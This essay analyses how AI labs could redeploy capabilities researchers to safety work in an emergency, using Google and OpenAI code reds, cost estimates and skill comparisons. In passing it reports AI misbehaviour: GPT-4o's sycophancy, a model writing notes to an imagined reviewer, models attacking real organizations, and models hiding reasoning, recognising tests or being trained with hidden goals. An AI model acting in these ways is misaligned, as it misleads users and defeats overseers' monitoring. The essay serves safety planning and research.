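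Anthropic faces a similar problem with its own forecast. It thinks its AI could plausibly fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens in January, the order for a move that takes two to three months was due in October 2026. Anthropic aims to comprehensively monitor its internal AI development by January 1, but to broadly harden its security only by July 1. The hardening may still be in time, because early 2027 is only the earliest date Anthropic considers plausible.

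Some benefits do come sooner. OpenAI's security sprint fixed dozens of serious problems on its first day. A halt can also provide more time, because a model can't attack anyone while it isn't running. But OpenAI's RL pause and its September pause were both too short for a move like Anthropic's.

Ordering the move early risks a false alarm. To compare the costs of moving early and waiting, suppose a move costs $100 million, of which about $45 million is wages for 150 engineers over three months, at Anthropic's reported average, and the rest is delayed products. Suppose also that the danger does $2 billion of harm to an unprepared company, and that an early move prevents three quarters of it. A company that waits still pays for the move when the danger arrives, which is too late to prevent any harm. All these numbers except the wages are invented.

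| Total cost | The danger arrives | The danger does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Order early | $600 million | $100 million |
| Wait | $2,100 million | $0 |

If the chance of the danger is p, ordering the move early costs 100 + 500p million dollars on average, and waiting costs 2,100p million. Ordering early is cheaper when p is above 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how much harm the reassigned staff prevent. If they prevent only a tenth of it, the threshold rises to 1 in 3.

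The 6 percent figure is also hard to use in practice. A company that gave the order every time the chance reached 1 in 16 would be wrong 15 times for each time it was right. At three months each, that is four years of emergencies for one real danger, and staff would stop believing the orders long before then. The company would do better to move a small group on a weak warning and more people as the evidence grows. Researchers moved on a false alarm would still make some useful repairs.

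The harm to other people could be far larger than the harm to the company. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the harm were $200 billion and the other assumptions stayed the same, an early order would be worthwhile once the chance of disaster reached about 1 in 1,500. Nobody can estimate the chance of a new kind of AI disaster that precisely.

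### Planning the decision in advance

Mengesha and colleagues start from this difficulty and argue that governments should prepare for AI crises without first ranking them by likelihood. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. Anthropic's April effort had a similar gap on a smaller scale, since it overlooked tests run by outside companies.

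The researchers propose collecting a deliberately varied set of scenarios and asking what a government would have to be able to do in each. Raters then judge whether the government could do each of these things without preparation, whether anything else could substitute for it, and how much it would help. In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 government capabilities and judged that all but one generally needed preparing in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the response fail. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is thin, because their own team made the ratings and rated each capability at most twice. A lab is also much smaller than a government and can improvise more easily.

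Two of their recommendations would still suit a lab: choosing a lead for each type of crisis beforehand, and checking the working relationships that a response would rely on. The second matters because, by their account of Chatham House's research, the networks that responded to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID formed only once the crises had begun. For a lab, this would mean agreeing now which research and product managers would release people, and to whom.

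Mengesha and colleagues also discuss "if-then commitments", in which a company decides in advance what action a particular finding will trigger. This lets the company settle who will act and how without predicting when. Existing commitments trigger safeguards, security measures or halts, but a lab could write one for staff, for example that a named group will report to the security chief for eight weeks if a model escapes its sandbox. The lab would have to choose the trigger itself, because the scenario method identifies what to prepare but not when to act.

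A lab would also need to rehearse moving its researchers. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it gave less priority to safety drills and more to continuous red-teaming, which means attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming can show whether a monitor raises an alert, but it doesn't test whether a research manager would release 50 people the next morning.

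## Code reds at Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI have moved staff about as fast as a safety emergency would require, though they did it to compete with each other. A code red is a company-wide declaration that one problem takes priority over other work. Google declared one in December 2022, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and OpenAI declared one in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, a strong new model. Neither company has said how many people it moved.

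### Google's answer to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google's search engine would lose visitors if people took their questions to a chatbot, and Google got more than 80 percent of its revenue from digital advertising. Its management declared a code red within three weeks, but who gave the order is unclear. The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* reported in March 2023 that someone in management had told employees to shift time and resources to AI, and that Pichai, the chief executive, swore it wasn't him.

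Pichai nevertheless joined a series of meetings on AI strategy and upended the work of numerous groups, according to Grant and Metz, also of the New York Times. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, attended several of that month's meetings, The Decoder reported in *Google plans chatbot search engine and 20 new AI products*. Deccan Herald noted that in previous years they had mostly visited to check on long-shot projects.

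Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build and release AI products until its annual conference in May. Trust and Safety staff normally protect users from abuse and harmful content. Grant and Metz had a memo and an audio recording, so their report that safety staff were reassigned is fairly reliable, but they didn't report what those staff did. If the staff tested the new chatbots for harmful answers, they were still doing safety work, but on the product launch's schedule. If they helped build the chatbots, Google moved them from safety to capabilities work, the opposite of an emergency redeployment. The story appeared on December 21, so the first transfers came at most three weeks after ChatGPT's release, and even sooner after the order itself.

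A memo told the team behind LaMDA, Google's existing chatbot technology, that a response to ChatGPT "takes precedence over other projects" in the short term. It warned some employees to stop attending certain unrelated meetings, according to CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors*. While that team worked on a chatbot, Apprentice Bard, the cloud division had its own code red project, Atlas, and another group was testing a search page that answered questions. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that management also wanted generative AI added within months to every major Google service with more than a billion users.

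Google also loosened its checks. According to Khaleej Times, an internal presentation described a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who review AI for fairness and ethics to approve products more quickly. Teams developing AI would find ways to review their own work, and the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief, had told employees that wrong answers carried much more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small startup. The plans in the presentation gave that concern less weight.

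Google announced its chatbot, which ran on LaMDA, under the name Bard on February 6, 2023 (Fortune, 2023). A promotional clip contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the press reported the mistake. Google opened Bard to a limited number of users in March. On April 20 it merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. The code red had temporarily put more of the company's researchers on the same models, and the merger made that change permanent.

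### OpenAI's answer to Gemini 3

Sam Altman declared OpenAI's code red in a memo on December 1, 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. The memo delayed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI's 'code red' forces slowdown in health AI agents*. A Wall Street Journal story reproduced in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reports that Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

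By about the next day, managers had told some staff in advertising, agents and shopping to work more on ChatGPT, according to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push, Reveals Internal Memo*. Altman encouraged temporary transfers and planned a daily call for the people responsible for the improvements. But some of the change consisted only of joining calls with the ChatGPT team, which a person can do while still spending most of the week on their old project.

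OpenAI treats code reds as routine. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company had declared them before and told employees to drop lower-priority tasks for a single goal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Brad Lightcap, the operating chief, told Fortune (2025) that a code red was "a way of forcing company focus", and acknowledged that it mattered more now that OpenAI had added so many people and projects. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, Altman said OpenAI had also declared one when the Chinese developer DeepSeek became a threat earlier in 2025. He said they usually lasted six or eight weeks and that he expected one or perhaps two a year. He compared them to the response to a pandemic, in which early action is worth much more than later action.

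OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11 and a new image model on December 16. Altman planned to end the code red after one more model in January, with better images, speed and personality. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* also gave January as the expected end. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced when the code red ended.

### What the orders sped up

The releases came so soon after the orders that most of the work must have been done already.

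| Release | Time from the alarm | What the company had beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Bard announced | 68 days after ChatGPT's release | LaMDA, and an earlier chatbot that Google had launched internally and dropped |
| First Gemini model | About a year after ChatGPT's release | Separate research at two labs |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 days after the memo | A finished model that outside customers were already testing |
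| OpenAI's image model | 15 days after the memo | Not disclosed, but almost certainly a model well into development |

GPT-5.2 is the clearest case of work that began before a code red. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the company had been building the model "for many months" and that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, inferred from several weeks of customer testing that the model was complete before the code red. Gizmodo reported that Altman had promised a new reasoning model for the following week in his code red memo.

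GPT-5.2's test results therefore can't be used to measure the effect of the code red. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, the model matched or beat human experts 70.9 percent of the time, up from 38.8 percent for GPT-5, released in August. On the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, it scored 55.6 percent, nearly 5 points above GPT-5.1. People who changed jobs on December 1 could hardly have contributed to either gain.

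They may have made ChatGPT faster or more reliable, which Altman also wanted, but OpenAI has published no before-and-after figures. Altman told Kantrowitz in mid-December that Gemini 3 had not had the impact the company feared. Two weeks of extra work is unlikely to explain that, so the alarm was probably too strong. Altman was still glad to have raised it, because Gemini 3 had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products.

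Google's code red had a larger effect, mostly by making the company more willing to release what it had. Grant and Metz wrote in December 2022 that Google had already built a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT but might be reluctant to replace search with it, partly because chatbots were poorly suited to showing ads. Less than seven weeks later, Google announced a chatbot. The first Gemini model, which the merged lab still had to develop, came out in December 2023.

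The same difference would probably arise in a safety emergency. A lab with a working monitor that covers only some of its training runs could extend it to more runs in days or weeks if it assigned enough engineers, much as Google released a chatbot it had already built. If nobody knew how to detect the kind of deception that caused the emergency, a code red would only start the research sooner.

### A code orange for a safety problem

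OpenAI has also used a lesser alarm, a "code orange", for a safety problem. According to the story that Low reproduced, the company had trained GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024, heavily on user signals. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers and recorded which one they preferred. Some staff warned that relying too much on these choices could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because users liked the result.

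By the spring of 2025 the model had become sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Some people who used it for long periods became delusional or manic, although OpenAI and others say it is unclear how much of this the chatbot caused. OpenAI declared the code orange that spring and put more resources into understanding and fixing the problem. It reduced the influence of user feedback in training, consulted mental health experts and sent some conversations to models it considered safer.

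GPT-5 was less agreeable than GPT-4o, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after many users objected. In October OpenAI said that changes to GPT-5 had made answers that didn't fully comply with its mental health guidelines 65 percent less common. OpenAI wrote the guidelines and measured compliance itself. It hasn't said how many people worked on the problem or whether any of them came from capabilities work.

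The same month, executives declared another code orange, this time to speed up ChatGPT's growth. The December memo called for "better use of user signals" to achieve the company's top priority, and gave as an example a first-place rank on LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of relying on user signals, and a spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Even so, about half a year after raising an alarm over a model that user signals had made sycophantic, OpenAI raised another that asked staff to use those signals more. A company may undo part of an emergency safety fix in its next emergency, especially if the fix makes the product less popular.

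### From an eight-week pause to a permanent change

OpenAI kept concentrating on its core models after January. Ten current and former employees described a shift of resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times in February 2026. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to test their ideas. The Sora and DALL-E teams, which made video and image models, felt neglected. One former senior employee said people outside the main projects felt like second-class citizens.

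Chen rejected this account, saying that foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute and investment and that hundreds of projects were exploring long-term questions. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can spend most of its compute on long-term research into language models while refusing compute to people who want to try something else.

The story linked three departures to the shift, but only one clearly involved a dispute over resources. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January after seven years. He wanted to study how models could keep learning from new data without forgetting what they knew, and people close to him said that leadership had refused him more staff and computing power. Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with his scientific approach, so Tworek might have been refused even if ChatGPT had not been competing for the same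 resources. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in 2025 and suggested that the company was straying from impartial research into promotion.

The third was Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research and went to Anthropic in January. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She was working on much the same problem that had prompted the spring code orange, so OpenAI lost an experienced safety researcher in an area it had recently treated as urgent.

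In mid-March, Simo told employees that OpenAI was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to Futurism's *Code Crimson*. On March 24, 16 weeks after the December memo, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. It also gave up handling purchases in its shopping service. The Sora app was to close on April 26 and outside developers were to lose access on September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, and the company was moving the team to longer-term work on robotics and on world models, which learn to simulate physical surroundings.

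Greg Brockman explained the decision mainly in terms of compute. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he told Kantrowitz that Sora belonged to a different branch of technology from the GPT models, and that the company couldn't sustain both. He said it didn't even have enough compute for its two main goals, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Image generation survived because OpenAI had built it on the GPT models. A research team can therefore lose its place because its models share too little with the company's main ones, even when the work is going well. Safety research on the GPT models doesn't have that weakness, but it competes for the same chips.

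OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team in November. It moved research staff under Chen and applied and hardware staff under Brockman, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. OpenAI said that robotics was still part of its strategy, and that its general models could now do work it had expected to require research like Sora. One Nvidia study supports that view. In simulation, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 74.8 percent of tasks, compared with 51 percent for the leading specialized models. Any Sora researchers who had moved to robotics in the spring were now being reorganized for the second time in about eight months.

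### What a safety emergency could copy

The part of OpenAI's memo that would be most useful in a safety emergency is the list of work that could wait. An employee who hears that safety comes first but still has an advertising deadline will probably work to meet the deadline. By naming advertising, shopping and Pulse, Altman gave people in those groups permission to be late. Google's instruction to skip meetings did something similar on a smaller scale. In a safety emergency, a lab's list would have to include some work on its next model, which is harder to delay than a shopping agent.

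Clear ownership would also help. OpenAI directed people to a single product that already had a head, Nick Turley, who publicly repeated the new priority on the evening of the memo. Google's effort had no acknowledged author and ran through several divisions at once. Google still shipped Bard despite the confusion over ownership, but a company can more easily tolerate three teams building rival chatbots than three teams that each assume another is securing the training cluster.

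Other features of the code reds don't apply so well to moving researchers into safety work. The staff who moved mostly knew the work already. Google's LaMDA team kept working with LaMDA, and an OpenAI engineer who moved from shopping features to improving ChatGPT was still building features for the same app. The engineers OpenAI sent to its 2026 security sprint, which it also called a code red, also had a fairly small change to make, because securing a service is fairly close to building one. A pretraining researcher asked to study whether a model is hiding its intentions would have much more to learn.

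Commercial code reds also have an obvious measure of success. OpenAI's staff could track daily ChatGPT users on internal dashboards, and more users eventually meant more revenue. Safety work rarely has such a clear measure and rarely pays for itself. It may also bring researchers less pay and status than building the next model.

At Altman's estimate of one or two code reds a year, lasting six to eight weeks each, OpenAI could be in a code red for 12 to 31 percent of the year. A safety emergency could easily begin during a commercial code red, when the people who are easiest to move have already been reassigned. In Google's 2022 code red, they included Trust and Safety staff. A lab that relies on the same kind of order for commercial and safety emergencies would have to decide in advance that safety emergencies take priority, and keep its safety teams out of commercial code reds.

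## Which researchers can do which safety work

Safety work covers a wider range of jobs than improving ChatGPT did, and a manager with permission to move 100 people still has to decide which jobs each of them can do.

No lab appears to have published a guide to which researchers can do which safety work. The labs' job advertisements and the tasks they gave people in 2026 suggest roughly these matches.

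| Safety work | Skills it needs | Nearest capabilities or product job | How close, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing and isolating systems | Networks, access control, cloud computing, knowledge of how attackers work | Infrastructure engineer, or product engineer for simpler repairs | Close. Both run large systems, but few product engineers have had to think like an intruder |
| Monitoring | Training classifiers, handling huge volumes of logs, recognizing odd behaviour | Engineer who keeps training runs going | Close for building the system, less so for deciding what it should look for |
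| Repairing RL environments | Writing tasks and scoring code, reading records of what the model did | RL environment engineer | Almost the same job |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Building evaluations, plus expertise in hacking, biology or chemistry | Benchmark engineer | The engineering carries over and the subject knowledge doesn't |
| Alignment training | RL, reward models, training data, judgement about good behaviour | RL or fine-tuning researcher | Close in method, but success is harder to confirm |
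| Interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers) | Large-scale engineering, open-ended experiments on a model's internal activity | Pretraining infrastructure engineer | Close for tools and data, further for making sense of the results |
| Theory of alignment (explaining when a model will keep to its values) | Mathematical and conceptual argument | Researcher who studies the mathematics of learning | Far for nearly everyone, because little of the engineering helps |

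### Jobs that don't match well

For dangerous-capability tests, an engineer who has built coding benchmarks can write the software that asks the model hundreds of questions and records its answers. But someone also has to judge whether the model's advice on growing a pathogen would work, and few RL engineers know much microbiology.

OpenAI organizes these tests by subject. A spokesperson said in August that it had research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson was disputing a Financial Times report that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team and given areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. Either way, engineers arriving from elsewhere would depend on a few specialists to tell them what to test. The exception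 is tests of AI self-improvement, which measure how well a model can do AI research, because capabilities researchers are the experts on that.

Interpretability requires a more even mix of skills. Anthropic wants candidates for its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* role to have at least five to ten years of experience building software and some experience with empirical AI research. Sample projects include collecting petabytes of records of a model's internal activity and making training code run efficiently across many chips. A pretraining infrastructure engineer does similar work every day, and the interpretability team already has a joint project with Pretraining. But Anthropic also wants people who are comfortable with ambiguity and question assumptions.

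One of the team's main obstacles was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that single neurons have no clear meaning. Good engineers could scale up a method for separating the concepts, and the team eventually found millions of them in one production model, but somebody first had to recognize that superposition was the problem to work on.

Theory is the worst match for researchers moved from capabilities work. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization, meaning how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. He doubts anyone can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, a lab with a few weeks would gain little by sending engineers to work on theory. It might do better to ask its existing theorists which experiments the engineers should run.

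### The case that the skills are the same

Labs hire for safety research much as they hire for capabilities research. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role requires significant engineering experience and some experience of empirical AI research, but only "some familiarity with technical AI safety research". Anthropic counts experience with RL and large computing clusters as a plus.

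The sample projects would also look familiar to a capabilities engineer. Staff train models to subvert the company's own safety techniques to test how robust those techniques are. They run RL experiments with several models to test AI debate, in which models argue against each other so that a judge can spot errors. They write scripts that generate test questions in bulk.

When Anthropic advertised for an engineer to keep its production models training smoothly, it listed experience with evaluation infrastructure and with observability tools, which show what a system is doing as it runs. A monitoring team needs the same experience. The job also involved responding to incidents, which is useful practice for an emergency.

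Job advertisements are limited evidence, though. They show whom a company would consider hiring, and a new hire usually gets time to learn from experienced colleagues. Applicants have also chosen the field, whereas in an emergency a manager may assign researchers to it.

Pachocki makes a stronger claim, that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was key to the first AI assistants. In this method, people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. His other example is monitoring a model's chain of thought, which became possible only because researchers had built models that reason in words. On this view, the people who know most about training reasoning models also know much of what alignment work requires.

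Pachocki leads research at a company that sells these models, so he has a reason to see safety and capabilities work as one. His first example, learning from human feedback, shows knowledge moving from safety to capabilities. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did much of the early work on it, and product teams then found it valuable. Knowledge may not move as easily from capabilities to safety.

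The alignment work that labs do during training overlaps more clearly with capabilities work. In August OpenAI was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL for its most capable models. Staff were improving reward models to catch unsafe behaviour across more tasks, training models to be honest about what they had done and could do, and closing loopholes in graders and tools. An RL researcher from a capabilities team could start on most of this with the tools they already use.

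Another advantage of capabilities researchers is that they already have permission to use unreleased models, know how to launch jobs on the cluster and have colleagues who can explain how a training run went. An alignment expert from a university may have better ideas but would need weeks to get the same access and knowledge, and during a security emergency the company would be especially reluctant to create new accounts.

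OpenAI's 2026 reorganization could make transfers easier. It put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). A manager who oversees both groups can move people between them without negotiating with another department, but could also move safety staff to capabilities work when a launch is late. Mark Chen told staff that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, but critics said a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product.

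### People who changed sides

Several well-known researchers have moved from capabilities to safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had spent most of his career making neural networks more capable when he began co-leading its Superalignment team in July 2023. That December the team published a study of whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Five months is quick for a new research programme, but some of the work may have started before the team was announced, and his co-leader, Jan Leike, had worked on alignment for years.

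John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder known for his RL algorithms, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus more on alignment, and left about six months later. Lilian Weng worked on robotics and applied research at OpenAI before she ran its safety systems. These careers show that strong capabilities researchers can take on safety roles, but they are weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary engineer could, because both researchers were unusually senior and had a large say in what they worked on.

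Anthropic also runs a fellowship for people who want to move into full-time safety research. It pairs fellows with mentors, helps them choose a project, and provides a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States, plus about $15,000 a month for compute. The company evidently expects newcomers to need close guidance, even those who chose this work. Engineers who move inside a lab would start with better access than the fellows, but they would need mentoring from the safety researchers who would be busiest in an emergency.

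Anthropic's spring move would be the best evidence, but the company has not said how long any of the researchers took to become useful.

### The case that the scarce skill is different

Engineering may become the least important part of the job. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers fix technical problems, because agents now did much of that work. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI said that people still set research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers gave to agents.

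If agents can write the code for alignment experiments, a lab gains less from moving people to safety work for their coding skill. The lab is then short of people who know which experiments would be informative. Pretraining researchers have good judgement about which changes to a model's design are worth a large training run, and some of that judgement will help in safety work, such as the ability to spot a badly controlled experiment. But knowing which signs of deception to investigate takes a different kind of experience.

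Engineers are still needed, however. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. When an agent breaks the training code, someone with years of RL experience is likely to notice sooner than a philosopher.

Newcomers to safety work may also struggle to tell whether they are doing it well, because it rarely has a clear measure of success. A capabilities researcher can usually see within days whether a change has raised a model's score on a set of programming problems. Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than other skills. He also thinks that being able to check whether an alignment technique works is arguably more important at present than the technique itself. Anthropic wanted a *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* to train models with better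 moral reasoning, more honesty and good character, none of which has an agreed score.

Progress on some safety problems can be measured with a score, and capabilities researchers' skills carry over well to those problems. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic described AI agents that worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, the problem Sutskever's team had studied. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers. Agents like these could help a lab make fast progress on such problems, so these are the problems where it least needs to reassign people.

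Researchers who have spent years raising benchmark scores may also choose safety problems that look like capabilities problems. If asked to make a model more honest, they might build an honesty test and train the model until its score improves. Mythos Preview's excessive disclaimers show how that can go wrong. They might also choose to repair RL environments, which is partly capabilities work. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and some capabilities researchers have thought hard about safety for years. Still, if a lab let everyone choose their own project, it could end up with many people working on reward models and very few looking for hidden goals.

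A lab can make it easier for capabilities researchers to move to safety work by choosing the research questions beforehand. In January 2025 Anthropic published a collection of technical safety problems that it wanted more people to work on. A lab could keep a similar list internally and make a named safety researcher responsible for each problem. Newcomers could then start on experiments while someone more experienced interpreted the results.

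### What happens when researchers change fields

Scientists change fields often enough for economists to measure the effect. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, studied millions of scientific papers and patents from the past five decades. For each paper, they compared the journals that the authors cited with the journals the same people had cited in their recent earlier work. If a counts the earlier citations to each journal and b counts those in the new paper, the size of the move, or pivot, is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

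pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 0 means the author cited the same mix of journals as before, and 1 means the author cited none of the same journals. An author who took 80 percent of citations from one journal and 20 percent from another, then reversed the proportions, would score about 0.53.

Hill and colleagues then measured how often papers were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year. About 7.4 percent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were, compared with about 2.2 percent of those furthest from it. This gap has grown over the decades, and it appears across fields, career stages and levels of productivity. It also appears across different kinds of collaboration, so pairing newcomers with experts may not remove it.

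COVID-19 is the case most like an emergency at an AI company, because the pandemic pulled in researchers from many fields at once. Papers about COVID drew unusually many citations, but among them, those by authors who had moved further from their earlier work still did worse.

Two other studies are consistent with these findings, though they disagree somewhat about experience. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that biomedical researchers' papers received about 25.7 percent more citations when the researchers specialized more by one standard deviation. The reward was smaller later in their careers, but specializing never hurt. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in their first 12 years or so, and more than average after that. The early pattern may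 arise partly because young scientists leave areas in which they are struggling. Together, these results suggest that a lab would lose less by moving senior researchers than junior ones, although Hill and colleagues found a penalty at every career stage.

Citations are a poor measure of much of the work a lab needs in a crisis. An engineer who blocks a route out of a sandbox publishes nothing that others could cite. A hit rate measures the chance of an important discovery. That chance matters for detecting deception but hardly at all for rewriting a faulty scoring script. Citations also depend partly on reputation, so newcomers to a field may receive fewer for equally good work.

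Another difference is that Hill and colleagues compared researchers who moved a long way with those who stayed close to what they knew, whereas a lab needs to know whether a researcher would do more good on safety, even at a disadvantage, than on the next model. Suppose moving to safety cuts the chance of an important result by the full amount, from 7.4 to 2.2 percent. The move would still be worthwhile if an important safety result were worth more than about 3.4 times as much as an important capabilities result, as it probably would be in a real emergency.

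It is also unclear how large a pivot a move from RL to alignment would be. AI researchers in both areas publish at the same few conferences and cite many of the same papers, so the formula would probably give the move a low score. The penalty may therefore be small, or journals may be too coarse a measure to distinguish someone who makes models better at programming from someone who studies whether models lie.

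### One engineer, two assignments

Suppose a lab asks an engineer who builds RL environments to repair flawed ones. She reads the records of tasks that a monitor has flagged, finds out how the model cheated, and reproduces the trick. She then rewrites the scoring, confirms that the task can be solved without cheating, and sends it to someone else for review.

A case from Anthropic shows how well an RL engineer's experience fits this work. In February, Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic traced the habit to environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer. An experienced RL engineer would suspect the environments almost at once, because models often carry habits from one training task to another. She could change the prompts, resume training from an earlier saved version and count how often the notes came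 back. The monitor would already have identified the problem for her, and she could use the count to check whether her fix had worked. Anthropic's environment owners were in much the same position when they repaired their own tasks in April.

A researcher reassigned to find out whether a model is deceiving its testers first has to decide what would count as deception. A model that gives a false answer may be mistaken, or it may be reading the evidence in a way that suits it. To show deception, she needs evidence that the model knew the truth and misled people anyway. Anthropic faced a version of this problem after its models attacked real organizations. By the end of August, it still hadn't established how far the models had realized they were on the real internet, or whether they had knowingly ignored the signs.

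Anthropic's staff were rerunning the models many times with targeted changes to the environment and inspecting the models' internal states. The engineer could launch the reruns on her first day, since she already runs models thousands of times and compares the results in her usual work. Choosing the changes is harder. If she removes the clues that a website is real and the model attacks it just as often, the result shows that the clues made little difference, but not why. The model may have missed them, or it may have noticed them and attacked anyway. She also needs a version in which the prompt states plainly that the website is real. If the model then stops attacking, its beliefs about the website probably mattered, but if it continues, the problem looks more like recklessness.

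An RL engineer's background could also mislead her. If she finds a measure of bad behaviour, she will be tempted to train the model until the measure improves. But if that measure comes from the test meant to catch deception, the model may learn to pass the test while still deceiving people. Researchers could then mistake a falling score for progress.

Reading the model's chain of thought would help, but Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and at solving problems without writing any down. The model may also recognize that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would, so Anthropic's researchers have measured how easily one can tell their simulated tests from real use.

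The lab could have a reassigned researcher practise on models with known hidden behaviours. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and used it to study how well auditors could find it. In 2026 they released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. Such models make it possible to score work on part of the deception problem, because the people who implanted the behaviour know the right answer. However, researchers can implant only the kinds of deception they have thought of.

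She could also help make more of these models. Training a model to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it under questioning is mostly RL work, so within days she could do it well, while an experienced auditor decided which secrets to implant.

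## Rotating staff through safety teams in advance

An RL engineer who audits a model for hidden goals for the first time during an emergency has to learn the tools, the people and the problem all at once. A rotation, a planned, fixed-length posting after which she returns to her old team, would let her do most of that learning during a quiet month. The rotation helps in an emergency only if enough of what she learned lasts after she returns.

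A former rotator needs accounts that still work a year later, on monitoring or testing systems she has used on real records. This conflicts with good security. Anthropic spent part of the spring cutting back permanent access, and leaving a hundred former rotators with live accounts would undo some of that work. A lab could keep the accounts switched off, let a named security manager switch them on, and have each person log in twice a year to check that their accounts work.

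She also needs to know particular colleagues, such as the person who decides whether an alert is real and the person who certifies a repaired environment. She should have finished one piece of safety work that somebody else reviewed and then used, such as extending a monitor to cover one more kind of training run. If she only watched others for three months, neither she nor the safety team would know what she could do alone.

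### A schedule and its yearly cost

Suppose a lab has 400 capabilities researchers and engineers and sends 20 of them at a time to its safety teams for 12 weeks. Four groups a year would fill 48 working weeks. These figures are invented.

| Weeks | What the person does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gets accounts, runs the team's tools on records from an old incident |
| 2–3 | Works beside a safety researcher, judging flagged records and comparing verdicts |
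| 4–10 | Completes one project that the safety team has chosen and wants to use |
| 11 | Hands the project over and fixes what the reviewer finds |
| 12 | Goes on call with the team |
| Every six months afterwards | Spends two days testing the accounts and repeating a short exercise |

The postings would take 20 person-years a year, or 5 percent of the capabilities staff's time. If each safety mentor spends a day a week on two newcomers, mentoring would take another two person-years. By the end of the second year, 160 people would have served, and their refresher days would take about 2.7 more. The total would be roughly 25 person-years, or about $30 million at Anthropic's average wage. Anthropic's spring move took about 37 person-years if its 150 engineers stayed for three months, so the rotation would take about two thirds as much staff time every year, whether or not an emergency came.

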